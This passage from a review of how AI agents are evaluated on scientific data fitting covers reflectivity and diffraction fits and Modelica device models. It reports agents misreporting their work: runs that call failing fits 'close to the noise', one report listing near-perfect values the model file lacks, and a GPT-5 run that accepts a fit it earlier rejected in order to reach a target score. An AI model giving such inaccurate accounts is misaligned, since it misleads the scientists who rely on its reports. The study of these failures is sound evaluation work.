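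In another respect, the benchmarks may be too easy. Qiu and colleagues accepted only papers that describe their methods in full, without leaving key steps to other references, and Ye and colleagues chose highly reproducible papers whose authors would help. An agent searching the literature on its own will also find papers that omit a step, misprint an equation or were corrected by a later erratum. Researchers could test how agents handle corrected misprints by planting a misprint in a paper, putting a correction where the agent can find it, and counting how often the agent still codes the misprinted equation.

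## Comparisons with expert fits in X-ray and neutron analysis

Measurements on real samples have no known answer, so researchers often judge an agent's fit by comparing it with an expert's fit of the same data, called a reference fit. Several groups have done this with X-ray and neutron measurements, where much of the skill lies in preparing the data and deciding when a fit is good enough.

### An expert's practice in thirteen steps

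X-ray reflectivity measures the thickness of very thin layers. An instrument sends X-rays onto a surface at a shallow angle θ and records how much the surface reflects as θ increases. The mirrors in this work repeat a pair of layers, such as cobalt and carbon, 20 times or more, and the thickness of one pair is the period, Λ. Reflections from successive pairs reinforce each other where mλ = 2Λ sin θ, where λ is the wavelength and m is a positive integer, producing sharp peaks called Bragg orders. At the usual wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the peaks are about 0.79 degrees apart for a period of 56 ångströms and 0.92 degrees for 48. Their relative heights depend on how each period divides between the two materials, and rough boundaries weaken the peaks at larger angles. The faint ripples between the peaks, called fringes, depend on the whole stack and its surface.

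Penkov and colleagues wanted an agent to fit such curves the way their expert does. The expert fitted a carbon film on glass and typed each step and the reason for it, while an agent took notes. For the mirrors, the notes drew on one of the expert's saved projects. The group condensed the notes into thirteen steps: read the curve, build a starting model, check what each parameter changes, scale the data, smooth them, trim them, set parameter bounds, choose the optimiser's settings, decide whether layer thicknesses drift through the stack, judge the fit, interpret the density, treat single films differently, and report. The report must include 22 items, so the agent cannot show only the numbers that favour its fit.

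Before this procedure existed, the agent had fitted six curves in three rounds, and the expert rejected the results. Every round had the same five defects:

- **Scaling.** The agent matched the data to the model at the wrong point. One fit put the plateau, where the surface reflects most of the beam, at 0.87 of the measured maximum, against 0.83 in the model.
- **Critical edge.** This is the angle at which total reflection ends. For the carbon film, the model gave a reflectivity of 0.127 at 0.26 degrees, where the measured value was 0.073.
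- **Fringe contrast.** The carbon film's three visible fringes had contrasts of 3.5, 6 and 6, but the model gave 17, 11 and 1.6. In a cobalt–carbon mirror, the fourth Bragg peak was about seven times too low.
- **Background.** The model levelled off at 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, below the measured background of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.
- **Roughness.** The optimiser used this parameter to compensate for other errors. It gave a cobalt layer 17.13 ångströms thick a roughness of 9.17 ångströms.

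Each fresh run of Claude Sonnet 5 received the procedure, one curve and the sample's nominal design. The runs had no access to the web or the expert's files, so the study tests fitting and judgement but not retrieving models. The expert had set six tolerances in advance.

| Quantity | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Period | Within 0.3 Å of the expert's value |
| Thickness of each layer | Within 1 Å |
| Roughness of each layer | Within 1 Å, on the correct boundary |
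| Height of every visible Bragg peak | Calculated height 0.75 to 1.25 times the measured height |
| Chi-squared, as the group defines it | Below 10 |
| Density | Not judged |

The limit on peak heights was stricter than the expert's practice. In the two reference fits for cobalt–carbon, the ratio of calculated to measured peak height ranged from 0.69 to 1.76.

| Material | Test | Agreement with the expert | Shortcomings |
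|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt–carbon (Co/C) | 2 mirrors, 6 runs | Thicknesses within 0.3 Å in five runs and 0.5 Å in the sixth | Two runs missed the height of one peak; one swapped the two roughnesses |
| Ruthenium–carbon (Ru/C) | 5 mirrors and a film, 12 runs | Every layer of the period within 1 Å | Six runs judged their own fits to have failed |
| Tungsten–boron carbide (W/B₄C) | 2 mirrors, 4 runs | Mean period within 0.22 Å; layers within 0.32 Å on one mirror | Layers off by 1.2 and 1.4 Å on the other mirror; no run met the limit on peak heights |

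The Co/C result is the least independent, because the group revised the procedure between rounds of testing on the same two mirrors. The other materials give a fairer test. Two of the Ru/C mirrors had periods about 20% longer than designed, and the W/B₄C mirrors had periods of about 56 ångströms instead of the designed 48. The agent recovered these longer periods from the curves, so it wasn't just repeating the design it had been given. It also found that the W/B₄C period increased from the surface down to the substrate. On one mirror, it measured an increase of 0.74 ångströms, compared with 0.76 in the expert's fit.

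All the checks missed one error in the Ru/C fits. These mirrors sit on an adhesion layer of ruthenium, nominally 200 ångströms thick. In three fits, the agent gave this layer a thickness of 144 ångströms, whereas the expert's values across the series ranged from 13 to 132. The agent's search had a lower bound of 133, which excluded all the expert's values. Under the procedure, the agent was supposed to widen the range only if a value reached a bound, and none did.

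### Seeds, thresholds and data preparation

For one Co/C mirror, which layer appeared rougher depended on the optimiser's random seed. The expert's withheld fit gave a roughness of 5.58 ångströms for carbon and 2.46 for cobalt, and two of the three seeds also produced fits with rougher carbon. But when the group added a thin carbon film to the model's surface, two of the three seeds produced fits with rougher cobalt.

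A simple theory of reflection, which ignores multiple scattering, shows why the peaks can't settle the matter. The height of a Bragg peak is proportional to

a² + b² − 2ab cos(qd)

where q = 4π sin θ/λ and d is the thickness of one layer. The factors a = exp(−q²σ₁²/2) and b = exp(−q²σ₂²/2) describe how the roughnesses of the two boundaries, σ₁ and σ₂, weaken their reflections. Swapping the roughnesses swaps a and b, which leaves the height unchanged. Penkov and colleagues likewise found that the competing fits had the same peaks and differed only in the fringes, which surface contamination also affects.

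The expert then decided that roughness would no longer count if the peaks matched. This makes physical sense, but the expert dropped the roughness tolerance only after the agent had failed to meet it. The expert used the same optimiser, so the roughnesses in the reference fit may also have depended on the random seed.

The second problem was the acceptance threshold for chi-squared, which this group defines without the noise variance, as noted earlier. The full formula is

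χ² = [1000/(N − 1)] Σ w_p w_θ [(log I + a − log R)/log R]²

where I is the measured intensity, R the calculated reflectivity and N the number of points. Here a is an offset that rescales the data, w_p gives extra weight to sharp peaks, and w_θ is either θ² or 1. Dividing by log R makes the same small percentage error count 25 times as much at a reflectivity of 0.1 as at 0.00001, before the other weights apply.

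The group set the limit of 10 using Co/C curves with four and six Bragg peaks. On Ru/C curves with ten peaks, two of the expert's fits exceeded it, with scores of 10.17 and 14.59. Much of the problem comes from the weights, which changed the score by factors from 0.61 to 22.31 across 158 fits. A weighted limit of 10 therefore corresponds to an unweighted limit anywhere between about 0.45 and 16. But only one of the six failed Ru/C runs failed because of chi-squared alone. Four failed because of a rule about when to accept drifting layer thicknesses, and the other because of a cap on the number of fits.

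For W/B₄C, the group changed the scaling and weighting and set a new limit of 1.3, which was too lenient. All four runs accepted fits scoring 0.88 to 1.29, although the seventh peak was 35 to 38% too low. The software contributed to the error by reporting peak heights on a different scale from the one used in the fit. The limit also ended one analysis of the second mirror too early. The expert's model of that mirror included layers of tungsten carbide around the tungsten, but the procedure adds such layers only when a simpler model fails, and the simpler model had met the 1.3 limit.

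The third problem was that the ranking of the two fits depended on who had prepared the data. For one Co/C mirror, the agent's structure scored 7.28 on the agent's preparation and the expert's scored 11.05 (lower is better). On the expert's preparation, the agent's structure scored 7% worse than the expert's. For the other mirror, the scores were 3.60 for the agent's structure and 5.49 for the expert's on the agent's preparation, but the expert's scored 12% better on the expert's preparation. Either comparison alone would therefore have been a poor reason to prefer one fit.

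The comparison between agents with and without the procedure is sounder because both used the same data preparation. On the expert's version of the data, the procedure lowered chi-squared from 6.95 to 3.44 for one mirror and by 17% for the other. A more capable model is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the improved fits came from Claude Sonnet 5 and the rejected ones from Claude Opus 5. The group also improved the software during the study, which may explain part of the gain.

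### What 5,000 synthetic fits added

Penkov and colleagues also made about 5,000 fits to synthetic curves from a Co/C mirror and a W/B₄C mirror of known structure. The fits recovered the period but not how the period was split between a heavy layer and its carbide. This matches the W/B₄C measurements, where the agent and the expert agreed on the period of both mirrors but disagreed about the layers of one.

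The synthetic data also exposed errors that a comparison with the expert's fit might not have revealed. The procedure used an X-ray wavelength of 1.5406 ångströms, a constant from the expert's laboratory, but the beam also contained a slightly longer wavelength. This made the fitted period 0.055 ångströms too short. An expert using the same constant would get the same wrong period, so the two fits would agree. Using the average wavelength, 1.54187 ångströms, reduced the error to less than 0.014 ångströms. Removing the θ² weight also brought the fitted cobalt thickness closer to the true value in 80% of the simulated noise patterns and reduced its typical error from 0.13 to 0.05 ångströms.

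These curves came from the same kind of model that the agent fitted, so the test can't show whether the model describes a real mirror. A real mirror's boundaries may contain compounds or gradual mixing that the equations omit.

### Rietveld refinement and its R-factor

In powder diffraction, a beam of X-rays or neutrons scatters from a powder of tiny crystals and produces a pattern of peaks. Each crystalline substance in the powder, called a phase, contributes its own peaks, which often overlap. Rietveld refinement handles this overlap by fitting the whole pattern at once, with parameters that describe the crystal structure, the specimen and the instrument. Analysts let the fit vary these parameters in stages because many have similar effects. For example, an error in the instrument's zero point and a change in the size of the unit cell, the crystal's repeating block, both move the peaks.

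The usual measure of fit is the weighted-profile R-factor:

R_wp = 100 √[Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ²]

where yᵢ is the measured intensity, ŷᵢ the calculated one and wᵢ the inverse of the noise variance. The top of the fraction is chi-squared. For counts, the variance is roughly the count itself, so the bottom is roughly the total number of counts. A perfect model has a chi-squared of about one per point, which gives it an R_wp of 10% if the pattern averages 100 counts per point and 1% if it averages 10,000. The score therefore depends on the exposure as well as the model. In Shin, Bridges and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them*, an agent's fits to one powder scored 14.93% for a ten-minute scan and 5.78% for a four-hour scan.

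A high background lowers R_wp too. Suppose peaks that rise 1,000 counts above a background of 9,900 cover a tenth of a pattern. A model with the right background and no peaks would have an R_wp of about 3%, below the 5 to 15% that Shin and colleagues give as typical for laboratory data.

R_wp can also be high for a correct structure. With no background and equal weights, a model with no peaks scores 100%. A model whose peaks are the right size but all miss the measured ones scores about 141%, because both sets of peaks count as errors. This can happen when every atom is in the right place within the unit cell but the cell is 1% too large. Refinement normally corrects such an error, but a local search can fail if the model's peaks start too far from the measured ones.

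In *Verifiable pXRD*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a case where refinement improved the R-factor but made the structures worse. They refined the output of PXRDGen, a program that generates crystal structures directly from a pattern and is not a language-model agent. On 100 simulated problems, refinement reduced the number of correct first answers from 47 to 32. Among the structures whose refinement succeeded, the median R_wp fell from 94% to 52%. Failed refinements left the original structures unchanged, so they don't explain the drop in correct answers. An R_wp of 52% is still a poor fit, which suggests that many refinements converged on wrong solutions.

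### Agents judging refinements

*AutoXRD* (Wu and Sun, 2027) tested ten language models on 134 tasks each, made up of 100 questions about diffraction and 34 complete analyses of measured patterns. The models averaged 88 out of 100 for reviewing the history of a refinement and 81 for deciding whether to accept a result. They did much worse at choosing the next refinement step (44) and estimating how much of each phase a mixture contained (33). In one case, nine of the ten models accepted a fit with a lower R_wp even though a new, unexplained peak had appeared in its residuals.

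Many complete analyses ran without trouble and gave wrong answers. In indexing, which works out the unit cell from the peak positions, 90% of runs passed the checks on execution and physical validity, but the average score for numerical accuracy was only 27. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, also judged the reports for 30% of the score on these analyses. This may have affected the rankings, but the indexing accuracy score came from numerical comparison.

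Shin and colleagues judged both the final fit and the steps taken to reach it. An expert supplied reference reports and a scoring guide with eleven criteria, and one agent repeatedly revised another until it met the criteria. The lithium-conductor scans all came from the same powder, with exposures from under two minutes to four hours. The fitting agent passed with the one-minute and 30-minute scans. With the four-hour scan, it produced a plausible fit but failed because it varied parameters that the expert's protocol kept fixed. It is unknown whether varying them made the structure less accurate.

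The scoring can also cause a failure. On the ten-minute scan, the agent correctly reported a single cubic phase but scored only 1 for phase identification. Shin and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to a report format that the automatic checker couldn't read. Their tests covered only single-phase samples, so they don't show whether the agent would notice a second phase.

### When an agent beats the expert's R-factor

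*Rongzai agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's refinements of neutron patterns from five materials with two specialists' refinements of the same data. The table gives R_wp in per cent for the two best of the four language models tested.

| Sample | GPT-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Specialist I | Specialist II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 3.37 | 4.18 | 2.94 | 3.53 |
| Lanthanum hexaboride | 2.86 | 2.65 | 2.09 | 2.70 |
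| Zeolite | 2.91 | 2.88 | 4.42 | 4.80 |
| Lithium-ion battery cathode | 5.36 | 5.06 | 5.40 | 5.70 |
| Sodium-ion battery cathode | 7.60 | 7.85 | 9.00 | 9.31 |

Each of these models beat both specialists on the last three samples, so the agent's advantage there doesn't come from picking the best model for each sample. These results show that the agent is good at lowering R_wp, but it's less clear whether its analyses were better. For the sodium cathode, Specialist I's peaks lined up with the data better than the agent's did at short neutron flight times. Li and colleagues observe that specialists try to get a good fit to as many individual peaks as they can. Peak positions determine the size of the unit cell, so someone who wanted to know that size might reasonably prefer the specialist's fit.

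The log of a GPT-5 run on lanthanum hexaboride shows how pursuing a low score can affect an agent's judgement. The agent aimed for an R_wp below 3% and raised the number of background terms from 6 to 8 and then 10. Early on, it had rejected a fit as unreliable, partly because the scale and absorption parameters were more than 99% correlated. It accepted the final fit, which had an R_wp of 2.78%, despite the same correlation. An instrumental peak-shape parameter also ended at 9.41, although the agent had earlier called a value of 0.674 stable.

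Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Their agents analysed 15 measured patterns from reactions of tungsten oxide with other compounds, and the researchers compared the results with fits that experts had deposited alongside the data. The expert fits had an average R_wp of 12.59%, and every version of the agent had a lower average. For one strontium sample, the expert fit included Sr₂WO₅, a phase missing from the agents' reference library. The agents could find it only by adapting the structure of a related compound.

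| What the agent received | Mean R_wp over 15 patterns | Runs that found Sr₂WO₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions only | 7.90% | 0 of 9 |
| Guidance and a search tool learned from synthetic problems | 6.71% | 3 of 9 |
| The simulator and scoring code | 5.98% | 0 of 9 |
| The simulator and scoring code, plus that guidance and tool | 6.49% | 5 of 9 |
| The simulator and scoring code, plus guidance learned separately | 6.44% | 1 of 9 |

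The version with the best average fit never found Sr₂WO₅, which made up about a quarter of the sample according to the expert. Another agent, running on Claude Opus 5, also missed this phase, although its R_wp on the sample was 9.74%, compared with the expert's 15.81%. It had fitted 12 unexplained peaks as part of the background, and without them its R_wp would have been about 15.8%, matching the expert's. These examples show that a lower R_wp than an expert's does not necessarily mean a better analysis.

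In other cases, the lower score probably reflects a better analysis. An expert fit for a copper sample used seven phase models and scored 45.05%. All six runs in the first two versions of the agent used two phases and averaged between 5.4 and 6.8%. Even for the strontium sample, the runs that found Sr₂WO₅ mostly scored between 6 and 8%, lower than nearly all the runs that missed it. One of the runs that found Sr₂WO₅ gave its share as 24.9% by weight, compared with 24.8% in the expert fit.

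R_wp was also reliable when every candidate had the same freedom to fit. Chen and colleagues pooled the structures from eight runs on each of 20 simulated problems. They fitted each structure with the same few adjustments for scale, background, zero point and peak width, and kept its atoms fixed. The correct structure was among the candidates in 18 problems, and it had the lowest R_wp in all 18. When an agent and an expert choose their own backgrounds and peak shapes, the difference between their R-factors reflects those choices as well as the structures.

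Choosing an acceptance limit for R_wp is harder than ranking candidates. On 200 simulated problems, a limit of 5.924% accepted only one of 59 wrong answers but rejected 72 of 141 correct ones. A limit of 6.66% rejected only 44 correct answers but accepted seven wrong ones. Chen and colleagues chose both limits after seeing the results, so a limit chosen in advance would probably do worse.

### The A-Lab dispute

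Disagreement over automated readings of powder diffraction patterns predates these agents. In November 2023, researchers described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. According to Chemistry World, they reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts over 17 days. Machine-learning software identified the products from their diffraction patterns. This was difficult because the targets were computer predictions, with no measured patterns to compare against. The calculations also overestimate crystal volume by about 4% on average, enough to move a peak at 30 degrees by about 0.4 degrees, so the researchers had to correct for this.

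Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected to the automated phase identification, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. A 2024 critique concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

In a later correction, *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team acknowledge the concerns about both the identification and the novelty of the structures. According to Briefly's summary of the correction, also titled *Author Correction*, a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The team also clarified that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The re-analysis therefore supports most of the identifications, but it doesn't restore the original claim of discovery, because chemists may already have known a compound that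 the system identified correctly.

### Experts as a standard of comparison

Agreement with an expert shows that an agent can reproduce that expert's practice, which is useful to a laboratory that wants to analyse hundreds of mirrors the same way without the expert present. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is true, especially when the agent learned from the person who judges it. Penkov and colleagues' procedure came from the expert whose fits served as the standard, and Specialist I likewise supplied most of the Rongzai agent's knowledge base. Any mistaken habit an agent learned from the expert would increase its agreement with that expert.

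Experts also differ from one another. Penkov and colleagues cite comparisons in which laboratories obtained different reflectivity results for nominally identical samples. An agent whose fitted thickness is within 1 ångström of one expert's might therefore be further from another's. If several experts independently fitted the same curves, evaluators could compare the agent's difference from any one expert with the spread among the experts.

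Settling a disagreement between an agent and an expert takes independent evidence. An electron microscope image of a cross-section could show whether the tungsten carbide layers that only the expert's model included exist. For powder mixtures, researchers can weigh the ingredients before the measurement, so that the composition is known without relying on anyone's fit. Wu and Sun used weighed fractions to score some of their phase-quantification tasks on real measurements.

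## Controlled experiments with a known answer

When an agent's fit differs from an expert's, comparing the two can't show which is right. With synthetic data, researchers know the right answer and can hide it from the agent. They can then count the agent's wrong answers, and change one part of the task to see whether the count changes.

### Sixteen language models as engineering suppliers

In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt gave agents the kind of job a company gives an engineering office. The agent received a short description of a device and some measurements, and had to return a working model with a report. It wrote the model in Modelica, a language for building simulations from library components such as springs, resistors and gears. Sixteen language models took part, and Frochte and Schmidt simulated four devices for them:

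- a mass on a spring, with damping that the description left out
- a sled on a spring, with friction that the description left out
- an electric motor with a flywheel
- a drive train, in which a battery powers a motor that turns a braked shaft through a gear

The fifth device was a real switching magnet, for which no reference model exists.

For each simulated device, the agent had two or three experiments to fit, one for validation, and the noise level of every output. It wrote its own optimiser and decided when the fit was good enough. Frochte and Schmidt then examined each result in several independent ways.

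| Check | What it tests | A failure it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The model runs and takes its physics from permitted components | Six drive-train models tracked the battery's charge in a way the rules excluded |
| Parameters | Fitted values lie close to the true ones | Eight runs put the mass on the spring about 1.05% too low, where the limit was 1% |
| Behaviour | Residuals are at most √2 times the noise on the fitting and validation experiments | 39 models missed the data they had been fitted to |
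| Physical invariant | The motor's electrical and mechanical power balance | One motor created energy |
| Report against file | The values in the report are those in the model file | One report listed nearly perfect values, but the file still held the starting values and missed the data by 750 times the noise |
| Expert reading | The parts of the model correspond to parts of the device | One magnet model had no outer pole |

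A run counted as solved if it passed the conformance and behaviour checks.

The threshold of √2 corresponds to a model error as large as the noise. If the noise has variance σ² and the model is off by b, the average squared residual is σ² + b², so the ratio of the typical residual to the noise is √(1 + b²/σ²), which equals √2 when b² = σ². The exact threshold hardly mattered here, since between 79 and 82 conformant runs would have passed at any value from 1.3 to 1.6.

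The threshold is lenient as a statistical test. The squared ratio is chi-squared divided by the number of points, so a fit to 100 points can have a chi-squared of 200 and still pass. For the decay curve in the first section, noise alone would give a chi-squared of 97 ± 14.

### What 138 runs delivered

Seven of the language models never met the threshold and dropped out after three tasks. The other nine produced 138 graded runs on the simulated devices.

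| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Solved | 80 |
| Above the threshold on the agent's own fitting data | 39 |
| Within the threshold on the fitting data, above it on the validation experiment | 6 |
| Model file without the fitted values | 2 |
| Failed conformance (five had no model that could be simulated, six broke the component rules) | 11 |

The 80 solved runs make up 58% of the total, but this isn't a success rate for agents in general, because the total excludes the seven weakest language models and Frochte and Schmidt added runs where the first three runs gave mixed or borderline results. Performance varied greatly between systems. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved all four tasks every time, although three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

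Of the 58 failures, 39 were fits that did not match the data they were fitted to, typically missing by 3.6 times the noise. The agents could have noticed this by dividing a number in their results by a number in the task description. All 39 runs used language models that met the threshold on some other task, so a general inability to fit models doesn't explain these failures.

Frochte and Schmidt had two language models classify the agents' reports by the problems the agents disclosed. In 23 of the 39, the agent named a residual above the noise or a weakness in the model's structure, but delivered the model anyway. It often blamed the noise or the component library. In ten, it described the fit as close to the noise although its own figures showed otherwise. In four, it gave the figures without judging them, and in one it gave errors below the threshold, which Frochte and Schmidt could not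 reproduce from the file. The last run stopped before the agent declared its work complete. A scientist who read these reports closely would therefore have found a warning in more than half of them.

Seventy-four of the 80 solved models had parameters close to the true values, and the other six lacked a counterpart to one of the listed parameters. But eight of the 80 failed at least one of five further experiments that no agent had seen.

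Some solved drive-train models also contained the wrong kind of friction, a constant torque instead of the true model's drag, which grows with speed. The shaft's speed stayed within 15% of its average during each experiment, so the two kinds of friction had nearly the same effect. When Frochte and Schmidt fitted both versions with the same number of free parameters, chi-squared differed by about 300 over 14,006 residuals. By any information criterion, that is overwhelming evidence for the true version. But the difference changes the ratio of residual to noise by only about 1%, which is far too little to detect with a threshold of √2. An agent that stops at the first model to pass will therefore miss a difference that comparing the two models directly would reveal.

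A model with the wrong physics can become inaccurate when the device changes. Frochte and Schmidt increased one parameter by 50% in the simulated device and in the delivered models. All 39 accepted models of the spring and the motor still met the threshold, but only 6 of 19 accepted sled models did, because the original experiments had not determined how the sled's friction worked.

### The same wrong mass from different language models

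On the spring task, eight runs by three language models put the mass between 1.04 and 1.06% too low. On the sled task, eight runs by models from four companies put it between 2.47 and 2.64% too low. Two of those runs agreed to four significant figures, although one used a model with 27.8 billion parameters and the other used a model with 1.6 trillion.

The cause was how the agents reconstructed the force on the device. The data file listed the force every 0.05 seconds, and in all 16 runs the agents joined these values with straight lines. The real force switched on abruptly, but joining the points turned the jump into a ramp, so the simulated force arrived about 0.025 seconds late on average.

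The fit then made up for the delay by changing the mass. This can be followed roughly on the spring task:

1. The mass is 2 kilograms and the spring's stiffness 8 newtons per metre, so the mass oscillates at about √(8/2) = 2 radians per second. A delay of 0.025 seconds puts the simulation 0.05 radians behind.
2. Frequency is proportional to 1/√m, so a mass 1.05% too low makes the oscillation about 0.53% faster. The simulation gains 0.0105 radians every second.
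3. It catches up after about five seconds, by which time damping has reduced the oscillation to about a third of its original size.

The wrong mass therefore makes the simulation match better, on average, during the part of the oscillation that is easiest to see. These runs still had residuals of 1.86 times the noise on their fitting data, and about 12 times on the validation experiment. The force in that experiment was a smooth wave, which straight lines reproduce well, so there was no delay for the wrong mass to offset.

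When Frochte and Schmidt fitted the true model structure with a straight-line input, they got nearly the same wrong values. With the correct input, they recovered the true values. They also compared the 38 solved runs on these two tasks with the 22 whose models did not match the data they were fitted to. Agents used plain linear interpolation in 17 of the failed runs and none of the solved ones. They checked the residuals for patterns in 16 of the solved runs and 19 of the failed ones, but in the failed runs they still did not find the cause.

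As with the repeated runs on the cavity data, close agreement didn't show that the answer was right. Here the runs shared neither a plan nor a code library, but agents built on unrelated language models all made the same plausible choice about the input.

### A motor that creates energy

An electric motor turning at speed ω generates a voltage k_e ω that opposes the current i, and the current produces a torque k_t i. For a permanent-magnet motor, k_e and k_t are the same physical quantity, and the Modelica library's component uses one value for both. In one drive-train run, an agent using the small open model Qwen3.8 rebuilt this component from separate blocks and fitted the two constants independently. It found k_e = 0.614 and k_t = 1.158, while the true value of both was 1.15.

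The model fitted superbly. Its residuals were at most 1.03 times the noise on every experiment the agent had received, and it passed the five hidden experiments as well. The equations show why the data could not expose the error:

1. The current obeys L di/dt = U − Ri − k_e ω, where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance.
2. Multiply U, R, L and k_e by the same factor. Every term grows by that factor, so the same current and speed still satisfy the equation.
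3. The torque k_t i contains none of the four scaled quantities, so the motion doesn't change either.
4. The experiments recorded only the battery current and the shaft speed. They therefore can't determine the factor. Requiring k_e = k_t would have fixed it.

In the delivered model, the battery voltage, resistance, inductance and k_e were all too small by a factor of about 1.87. These parameters are structurally non-identifiable from current and speed, so more measurements of those two quantities would not have helped.

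A power balance immediately reveals the error. The electrical power going into the coupling is k_e ω i, and the mechanical power coming out is k_t i ω, so the output is always k_t/k_e, or about 1.89, times the input. Over the 20 seconds of the first experiment, the motor took in 31.4 kilojoules and delivered 59.2. A voltmeter would also have revealed the error, since the model's battery supplied about 134 volts at the start, while the simulated one supplied about 250.

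In its report, the agent listed both constants and said that the data required them to differ. The run failed the conformance check because of an unrelated fault in how it modelled the battery. Frochte and Schmidt point out that the run would have counted as solved if it had used the same equations with a permitted battery component.

This was the only such failure among 68 motor models. In 64, the agent had used the library component, which conserves energy automatically, and in three others it had rebuilt the coupling with a single constant. The case shows that a nearly perfect fit can violate basic physics, but one case is too few to estimate reliably how often that happens when agents write their equations from scratch.

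### Stating the threshold

The original task description gave the noise level but did not say how close to it a fit had to come. Frochte and Schmidt tested whether that omission contributed to the 39 poor fits. They reran three combinations of language model and task where such fits had been common, using three versions of the description. The first was the original, the second added the threshold of √2, and the third also told the agent to compare its errors with the threshold, repair its fitted model if necessary, and say so if the model it delivered still failed.

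| Language model and task | Original text | Threshold stated | Threshold and instruction to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, spring | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, sled | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8, sled | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In total, 13 of 24 runs with a stated threshold succeeded, compared with none of the nine without one. Some combinations had extra runs, so a fairer comparison uses only the first three runs of each combination, which gives 9 of 18 compared with 0 of 9. If the wording made no difference, a split that extreme would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

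The agents also reported their results more candidly. With the threshold stated, the agent compared its errors with it in 23 of the 24 runs, and the remaining run ended without a report. No agent described a failing fit as close to the noise, whereas agents had done so in four of the nine runs with the original text. But the agents could not tell from the threshold what was wrong with a fit. In every successful run, the agent had replaced linear interpolation of the input with a better method. In six Sonnet 5 runs on the sled, the agent correctly reported that it had failed but did not find the cause.

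Frochte and Schmidt chose these combinations because the agents had failed on them, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere. But the repeated runs with the original text rule out bad luck as the explanation for the first failures. The stated threshold also applied to the validation experiment, so an agent that kept repairing its model until that experiment passed was in effect using it to choose the model. This makes the validation experiment a weaker test of the result.

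### A real magnet

For the switching magnet, the measurements came from a laboratory and the device's builder acted as the client. Nobody expected a model made of simple components to reproduce every bounce of the moving part, so Frochte and Schmidt judged each model by nine features of its behaviour, such as closing times and peak speeds. Models from 14 of the 35 runs passed on all nine. Under the √2 rule, with a scale based on small timing errors, only one would have passed.

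The feature list was lenient. It passed five of seven models that the builder rated "not good" without knowing which language model had produced them.

Two accepted models behaved almost identically but represented the magnetic circuit differently. Opus 5 built the circuit from parts with realistic dimensions, and its pole radii were within 10% of the measured ones. In Kimi K3's model, the fitted lengths and areas matched no part of the device. For a new design, the builder would have adapted the first model but refitted the second.

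Agents produced better models when given better information. When the builder supplied a scaled drawing, four of five Opus 5 runs included a pole radius within 1% of the measured value, which the agent could only have read from the drawing. Qwen3.8 delivered no usable model in three attempts with the original description. With the full briefing, it delivered one in all five attempts, though each model missed two to five features.

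### Agents that choose their own experiments

The agents in the Modelica study had to work with the data they received. In *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) let SciExplorer, an agent based on GPT-5, run its own simulated experiments. It was told little more than how many coordinates or particles a system had. It chose starting conditions, observed the results, wrote analysis code, and submitted a model.

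| Type of system | What the agent controlled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Starting positions and velocities | At least one correct model in five attempts for all but three systems; weaker with unfamiliar forces |
| Waves and fields | The initial shape of the field | At least one correct model in six attempts for all but one system |
| Quantum spins changing over time | The initial state | Good on standard models; only occasional progress when most of the spins were hidden |
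| Quantum spins at lowest energy | Which quantities to measure | Good overall, but some wrong models fitted every measurement the agent had made |

The agent failed in every attempt at only one wave system, which had an artificial term, sin(0.1|φ|²)φ, that doesn't occur in any familiar theory. Nägele and Marquardt conclude that the agent favours familiar models, as a human physicist would. This tendency helps when the sample follows standard physics but is a disadvantage otherwise.

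Counting only the best of five attempts makes the agent look more reliable than it is on a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time, at least one of five will succeed 92% of the time. Nägele and Marquardt argue that a scientist can identify the best model by testing the models on new data. Their agent reliably recognised the correct attempt when there was one, but when every attempt was wrong, it often failed to choose the one closest to correct.

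A review of all the failed attempts also found four recurring problems. The agent ran too few kinds of experiment, overlooked a clue (usually in a plot), found the right equation with wrong numbers, or, most often, stopped analysing too early. In the quantum tasks, wrong numbers mostly came from a flipped sign or a missing factor of two, errors that a person could easily make too.

Noise made the results less consistent, but on each of the four systems tested with noise, at least one of six attempts still found a highly accurate model. The choice of language model mattered more. On each of two test systems, GPT-5 mini succeeded once in five attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded. These language models are now old, so current agents may fail less often.

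The scoring for mechanical systems was somewhat generous. It averaged R² over the predicted velocities and accelerations, and any model that tracks velocity gets the velocities right automatically. An attempt counted as failed if it scored below 0.99. For a system with one coordinate, reaching that score requires an R² of only 0.98 for the accelerations, so a model could leave out a force about a seventh as large as the typical total and still pass.

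### Leaving the judgement to statistics

SciExplorer's language model proposed the equations, planned the experiments and decided when to stop. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, confines the language model to proposing equations. Ordinary software fits each candidate and gives it a weight, which in the chemistry tests is proportional to exp(−BIC/2). A candidate whose BIC is 10 points higher than another's gets less than 1% of the other's weight. The software then picks the next experiment where the leading candidates' predictions differ most. If even the best candidate predicts badly, the software prompts the language model for new ones. The language model therefore can't accept a poor fit, as many agents in the Modelica study did.

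Murphy tested the system on simulated enzyme reactions, diabetes patients and nerve cells. To reach a given accuracy, it needed fewer experiments than the alternatives, which included language models that predicted outcomes directly from the data. The tests measured how well it predicted new experiments, not whether its equations were right, because, according to Murphy, different hidden mechanisms can lead to similar predictions. In the diabetes tests, one learned model had six internal variables, while the simulator had 13.

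Three enzyme reactions, each after 15 experiments, show how prediction and mechanism can come apart. A prediction error below 0.05 counted as a pass.

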